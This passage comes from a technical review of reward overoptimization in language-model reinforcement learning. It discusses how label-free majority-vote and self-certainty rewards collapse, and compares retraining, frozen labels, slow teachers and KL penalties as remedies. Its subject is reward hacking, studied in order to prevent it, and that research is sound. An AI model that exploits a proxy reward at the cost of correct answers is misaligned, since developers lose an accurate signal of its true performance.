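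The heavy-tail argument doesn't apply to the majority-vote reward. That reward can't exceed 1, so a policy can't earn an enormous reward while staying close to its starting point. For any score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, neither the average reward nor accuracy can change by more than about 7 percentage points.

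This doesn't protect accuracy under stronger optimization. In the example with a wrong majority of 0.6, sharpening lowers accuracy from 0.4 to 0 without any extreme score, because the reward only has to be higher for the wrong answer than for the right one, and both can be ordinary answers. Self-certainty has no upper limit, so Pinsker's inequality doesn't apply to it, and researchers would have to measure its tail.

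*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The policies in the heavy-tail theorem show the weak form, because they end up about as good as they started. Some label-free collapses show the strong form, including the soft-vote run described earlier, whose reward left almost no room for extreme values.

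"Heavy-tailed" can mean something different for bounded rewards. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), which studies selection among responses from a fixed policy, uses the term for rewards that cluster near their maximum. A saturated vote is heavy-tailed in that sense, but the theorem about KL penalties does not apply to it.

### Is it Goodhart's law at all?

One could object that label-free collapse is a different problem. The vote measures agreement, and a policy that answers 1 to every problem does agree with itself. On this view, the measure worked, and the mistake was to target agreement when the goal was correctness. Maier and colleagues distinguish between a model that falls short of its training objective and an objective that differs from what the developer wanted. A collapsed policy with a perfect vote reward has met its objective, so the fault must be in the objective.

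That much is right, but it doesn't rule out Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires a relationship between proxy and goal that optimization then destroys, not a faulty measurement. Maier and colleagues likewise treat a badly chosen objective as one of the conditions under which Goodhart's law applies. The objection would also exclude reward models, which compute their own scores correctly too. The developer's mistake is to treat those scores as quality. Label-free training similarly uses pseudo-labels in place of true ones.

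The objection that there was no relationship to destroy holds for a single problem whose majority answer is wrong from the start, because agreement never indicated correctness on that problem. Across many problems, agreement usually did indicate correctness before training. In the earlier set of ten problems, six have correct majorities at 0.8 and four have wrong ones at 0.35. With eight samples per problem, more than 99% of unanimous votes are right before training, because the wrong majorities almost never produce a unanimous vote. Sharpening changes no majority answer but makes all ten votes unanimous, so unanimity no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and only 60% of unanimous votes are right.

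Researchers could check for this in a real run by recording, at each checkpoint, the share of unanimous votes that are right on held-out problems. If that share falls as agreement rises, training is destroying the relationship between agreement and correctness, as Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires. If the share is low from the start, agreement was a poor target for that model and those problems.

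## Does it help to freeze, refresh or constrain the reward?

If training makes the reward a worse measure of the true objective, a developer can refresh the reward using the current policy's responses. Reward model developers do this by collecting new comparisons between rounds, and majority voting does it at every step. Only the new comparisons contain judgments from outside the policy. Retraining reward models has reduced overoptimization in experiments, but several changes that stabilized label-free training slowed or stopped the refresh.

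### The retraining formula

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning formula to a policy that covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. Every round contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k))$, so the total is

$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward. It leaves the $\alpha$ term unchanged, so it doesn't recover the losses that Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional Goodhart.

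An equivalent form is $R_k(d) = k\,R_1(d/k)$, which stretches the single-round curve by a factor of $k$ in both directions. With the earlier illustrative constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, one round peaks at a gold reward of 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5, and four rounds peak at 7.2 when $d$ is 17.9. Dividing $d$ and the gold reward by their values at the peak still gives the curve $x(1 - \ln x)$, so one can't tell from the shape alone how many times the developers retrained.

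The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some maximum $k$, because the original formula fails over very short distances. With the illustrative constants, the formula gives a gain above the theoretical limit when the distance is below about 0.36, so a total distance of 4.5 allows at most about 12 rounds.

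A majority-vote run of 500 steps refreshes its reward 500 times. Putting $k = 500$ into the formula would add about 11 standard deviations to the peak of 1.8, but Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at around 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The formula doesn't hold for such short rounds, and majority voting would violate the assumption of constant coefficients even with only a few rounds.

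### What a refreshed vote lacks

For $\alpha$ to stay constant, each new proxy must be as useful at the start of its round as the previous proxy was at the start of its own. Fresh gold labels make this plausible. Suppose the first reward model overrates long answers and the policy learns to pad its responses. In the next round, the gold model compares these padded responses and scores the less padded ones higher. A reward model trained on these comparisons can learn to penalize the padding that the first one rewarded.

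A new vote does not provide this correction. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.35, the correct answer has 0.30, and the rest is spread over other answers. With enough samples, the vote picks the wrong answer, and the correlation between reward and correctness is −0.48. After training has raised the wrong answer to 0.60 and reduced the others in proportion, the correlation is −0.58. Every new vote picks the same wrong answer, so the equivalent of $\alpha$ for this problem starts negative and becomes more negative.

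Anyone who knows the policy's probabilities could simulate the vote, so the vote adds no further information about the right answer. A gold label can show that the policy is wrong even when all its samples agree.

Refreshing a vote can still help while the policy is improving. Wilson and colleagues found that training on other problems can turn wrong majorities into right ones, and a stored vote misses these corrections. But if the policy deteriorates, a refreshed vote reflects the deterioration and rewards it.

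### Four rounds of reward-model retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining of the reward model with a 410-million-parameter policy. The main proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model provided the labels. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy. They then optimized the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

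In the first round, gold scores fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the initial policy kept positive gold scores at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The distributions of proxy and gold scores still moved apart at high KL divergence in every round, so retraining reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

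Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. This gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data helps. But using only the newest 1,000 comparisons also gave much better results than the first round, which had the same amount of data. That improvement must have come from labeling responses closer to those that optimization produces.

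Averaging the scores or parameters of successive reward models added little benefit when the proxies had 70 million parameters. When they had 160 million, averaging the scores worked almost as well as combining all the data.

These results don't test the retraining formula directly. The best runs restarted from the initial policy in every round, so their distances did not accumulate across rounds. The version closest to the formula, which continued from the previous round's policy, did worst. It overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A version that sampled its comparisons in the same way but restarted from the initial policy improved in every round.

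The formula can explain part of this failure. It predicts a benefit from dividing a given distance into shorter rounds, but Wolf and colleagues ran every round at full length. If each of the $k$ rounds continues past the point where its gain returns to zero, each produces a loss. The researchers also point to falling entropy in the policy. As the policy's responses become more alike, the gold model has less to compare, so new labels become less useful.

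As a compromise, they also started each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final parameters. Average gold scores improved steadily, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. Fresh labels therefore work better when the developer also discards the damaged policy or stops training before it is badly damaged.

Wolf and colleagues connect retraining to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they are later applied to. A reward model is performatively stable if optimizing a policy against it and retraining on that policy's responses produces the same reward model. Such a model still fits the gold labels as well as it can on that policy's responses, so the policy has not overoptimized it. Retraining is not guaranteed to reach this point quickly, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO finds.

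Majority voting is also stable once all responses to a problem agree, but this stability is not evidence that the agreed answer is correct, because the voting uses no gold labels.

### Freezing the pseudo-labels

Shafayat and colleagues fixed the labels before training. They took majority votes from the initial Qwen2.5-Math-7B model and trained the policy against the winning answers. This run remained stable, and its accuracy was comparable to that of voting at every step. They conclude that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can contribute to instability.

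Stored labels remove the incentive to give one answer to every problem. When the reward comes from a vote among the current policy's answers, a policy that always answers 1 earns the full reward. If 2% of the stored labels are 1, the same policy earns an average reward of 0.02. To earn the full reward, it has to match the stored labels, which are different for nearly every problem. Stored labels keep the initial model's mistakes, but training on them can still improve accuracy on other problems when the errors largely cancel.

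Accuracy did fall to zero in He and colleagues' run with constant majority-vote rewards, but they had also sampled the responses only once. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the policy wrote new responses at each step, and a response that switched to a common default answer lost its reward. Freezing the labels can prevent such a switch only if the program keeps grading the policy's current responses.

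With confidence rewards, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues saw exploitation only with the frozen scorer. A frozen confidence scorer scores any text, even text it has never encountered, so the policy can search for text the scorer overrates. A stored answer leaves much less to exploit, because a response earns the reward only by ending in that answer. The two findings don't conflict, because whether freezing helps depends on what the developer freezes.

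### A slowly updated teacher

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, looked for a middle course between current and frozen votes. They kept a second copy of the model, called the teacher, which generated eight responses per problem and supplied the majority answer. The policy earned a reward for matching it. After each step, the teacher's parameters moved slightly towards the policy's:

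$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow a\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}.$$

The weight $a$ rose from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher went from averaging over roughly the last 100 steps to averaging over roughly the last 10,000.

Training on about 14,100 DAPO problems collapsed with ordinary majority voting but not with the slow teacher. Zhang and colleagues also tested a frozen teacher. The table shows accuracy after training on these problems, except that the scores for ordinary voting are from before its collapse.

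| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% | 20.9% | 39.2% | 10.5% |
| Current policy's vote | 78.6% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 17.6% |
| Frozen teacher's vote | 78.0% | 51.7% | 45.0% | 17.9% |
| Slow teacher's vote | 80.6% | 54.4% | 49.8% | 19.7% |
| Reference answers | 86.6% | 61.8% | 49.4% | 25.9% |

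Across two models, two training sets and four mathematics tests, the slow teacher scored higher than the frozen one in 15 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other, although its lead on any single test is small enough to be partly chance. Pseudo-label accuracy helps explain the lead. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it stayed at around 25% with the frozen teacher and rose steadily with the slow one. With ordinary voting, it rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero.

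The collapse that the teacher prevented was severe, but it did not always extend to other tasks. Under ordinary voting, Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 73.4% to 2.8% on MATH-500 but only from 53.0% to 52.8% on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code. In one example from a policy trained on votes, the reasoning reached the correct result, but the final answer was 0. The self-certainty reward did broader damage, cutting the CRUX score from 50.1% to 8.1%.

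A slow teacher should delay a runaway default answer rather than rule it out. In a simplified model, let $u$ be the policy's small push towards one answer on every problem and $v$ the teacher's. The policy follows the teacher at rate $c$, and the teacher averages over $\tau$ steps:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = c\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{u-v}{\tau}.$$

The push then grows exponentially at the rate

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{1+4c\tau}-1}{2\tau},$$

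which is positive for every finite $\tau$. With an invented value of $c = 0.1$ per step, the push doubles every 7 steps when the policy votes for itself. It doubles every 26 steps with $\tau = 100$ and every 223 steps with $\tau = 10{,}000$. Only a frozen teacher stops the exponential growth entirely.

The published runs lasted 300 to 330 steps on the DAPO problems, which is too short to show whether this delayed growth eventually causes collapse. With one teacher update per step, the initial policy still has about 22% of the weight in the teacher's final parameters after 300 steps, while the policies from the last 50 steps have less than 2%. Late in the run, the teacher is therefore almost frozen, and a policy that started to collapse would barely affect its own labels before training ended.

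Zhang and colleagues also tried a method without a teacher. A 32-billion-parameter model reworded each problem, and the majority answer to each version served as the label for the other. Training remained stable on MATH but still collapsed on the DAPO problems. The researchers suggest that the reworded problems differed more from the originals on MATH. Rewording can expose answers that depend on a problem's wording, but it can't detect a policy that gives the same answer to every problem, because its answers to both versions will match.

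### KL penalties

In Gao and colleagues' runs with reward models, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. Wolf and colleagues also used a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, but gold scores still fell below zero in the first round.

In label-free training, a penalty has not reliably prevented collapse either. Shafayat and colleagues' policy collapsed despite a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. In He and colleagues' tuning runs, varying the penalty's strength did not reliably prevent collapse. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, adding a penalty slowed the decline on programming problems but did not prevent it.

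The size of the coefficient helps explain these results. If 60% of a policy's answers agree with the majority, reaching full agreement raises the average reward by 0.4. With a coefficient of 0.001 per nat over the whole response, the penalty cancels this gain only when the KL divergence increases by 400 nats. Switching to a default answer can require far less divergence. If the initial policy gives that answer to a problem with probability 0.01, making it certain requires at least $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, and the penalty at that minimum is about 0.0046.

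In principle, even a weak penalty favors ordinary sharpening over a default answer, because making each problem's own majority answer certain earns the same full reward at a lower KL divergence. If that answer starts with probability 0.6, the divergence is only 0.5 nats. But the two penalties differ by about 0.004, while agreement raises the reward by 0.4. If updates on many problems push the shared parameters towards one answer, the penalty does little to stop them.

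A stronger penalty for moving away from the initial policy could limit sharpening. By the earlier formula for the odds, limiting a majority answer to 20 times its initial odds would take a coefficient of about 0.33, hundreds of times larger than the one Shafayat and colleagues used. This penalty would limit correct and incorrect majority answers equally, so it would also reduce the early improvement.

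The reference policy matters too. Zhang and colleagues also used their slow teacher as the reference for the KL penalty, so the reference changed during training. The penalty therefore kept the policy close to the initial model only to the extent that the teacher still resembled that model.

### Adding other information

A small amount of outside information can help even if it never enters the reward. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, as a labeled validation set. Stopping training when accuracy peaked on those problems kept accuracy on the other tests close to its best. This method catches the decline and requires a few hundred reference answers at most, though it doesn't make the reward more reliable.

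They also tried training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. One version chose problems by the initial model's success rate, which requires reference answers, and another by how often the majority answer appeared, which doesn't. Neither run collapsed in three passes through the data, and performance nearly matched training on the full set with reference answers. The same subsets also prevented collapse in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is larger than most models in this literature and had collapsed on the full set.

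The vote reward on the easy problems soon settled around 0.9. Most responses already agreed with each other, which left little training signal and may explain why the policy never learned to give a default answer. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that collapse could still occur with more training.

*RESTRAIN* penalizes overconfidence and low agreement, which can protect the policy from unreliable votes. But the penalties rely on information from the policy itself, so they can't distinguish a wrong answer that nearly all samples share from a correct one. A verifier trained alongside the policy has the same limit if its labels come only from the policy's votes. It may generalize from problems where voting works, but it has no independent evidence on problems where voting fails.

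Tools can provide such evidence. Liao and colleagues propose a method in which tool verification helps decide which answers count in the vote. The result of a program's calculation comes from outside the policy, so it can contradict a majority answer based on an arithmetic mistake. The protection is only partial if the model writes the program, because the model may misunderstand the problem and make the same mistake in both the program and the solution.

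A model can also check its own answers without a tool, and this works best when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, finding $3 \times 7 + 5$ may take several attempts, but checking it takes two operations. Reward accuracy dipped during training and then recovered, whereas under majority voting it kept declining. The policy still judges its own answers, but the numbers and target in the prompt determine which answers are correct. Most mathematics problems can't be checked this simply.

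### How long the runs lasted

A run without collapse shows only that training was stable for that long. Shafayat and colleagues' training on MATH looked stable at first, but accuracy collapsed when they continued for more than two passes through its 12,000 problems. Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed only after about 200 steps, so a run of 170 steps could have ended before the collapse. The table compares runs by the number of prompts they covered, counting repeats.

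| Training method | Models | Problems | Prompts covered | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Full DAPO set | 6,400–9,600 at the peak | Yes |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | More than 24,000 | Yes |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Easiest third of DAPO | About 17,400 | No |
| Labels from reworded problems | Qwen3 and Llama models | DAPO, about 14,100 problems | Up to about 42,000 | Yes |
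| Slow teacher's vote | Qwen3 and Llama models | DAPO, about 14,100 problems | About 38,000–42,000 | No |
| Majority vote, most stable settings | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | DAPO, about 17,000 problems | About 70,000 | Yes |

The slow teacher lasted longer than ordinary voting under the same training settings, which is good evidence that it helps. But its longest run covered fewer prompts than He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run, which eventually collapsed. The models and settings differ, so the slow teacher wouldn't necessarily fail at the same point.

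A much stronger test would be to extend the slow-teacher run from 300 to 3,000 steps, with the schedule stretched to fit. The initial policy would have almost no weight in the final teacher, so the labels would depend almost entirely on what the policy had become during training.
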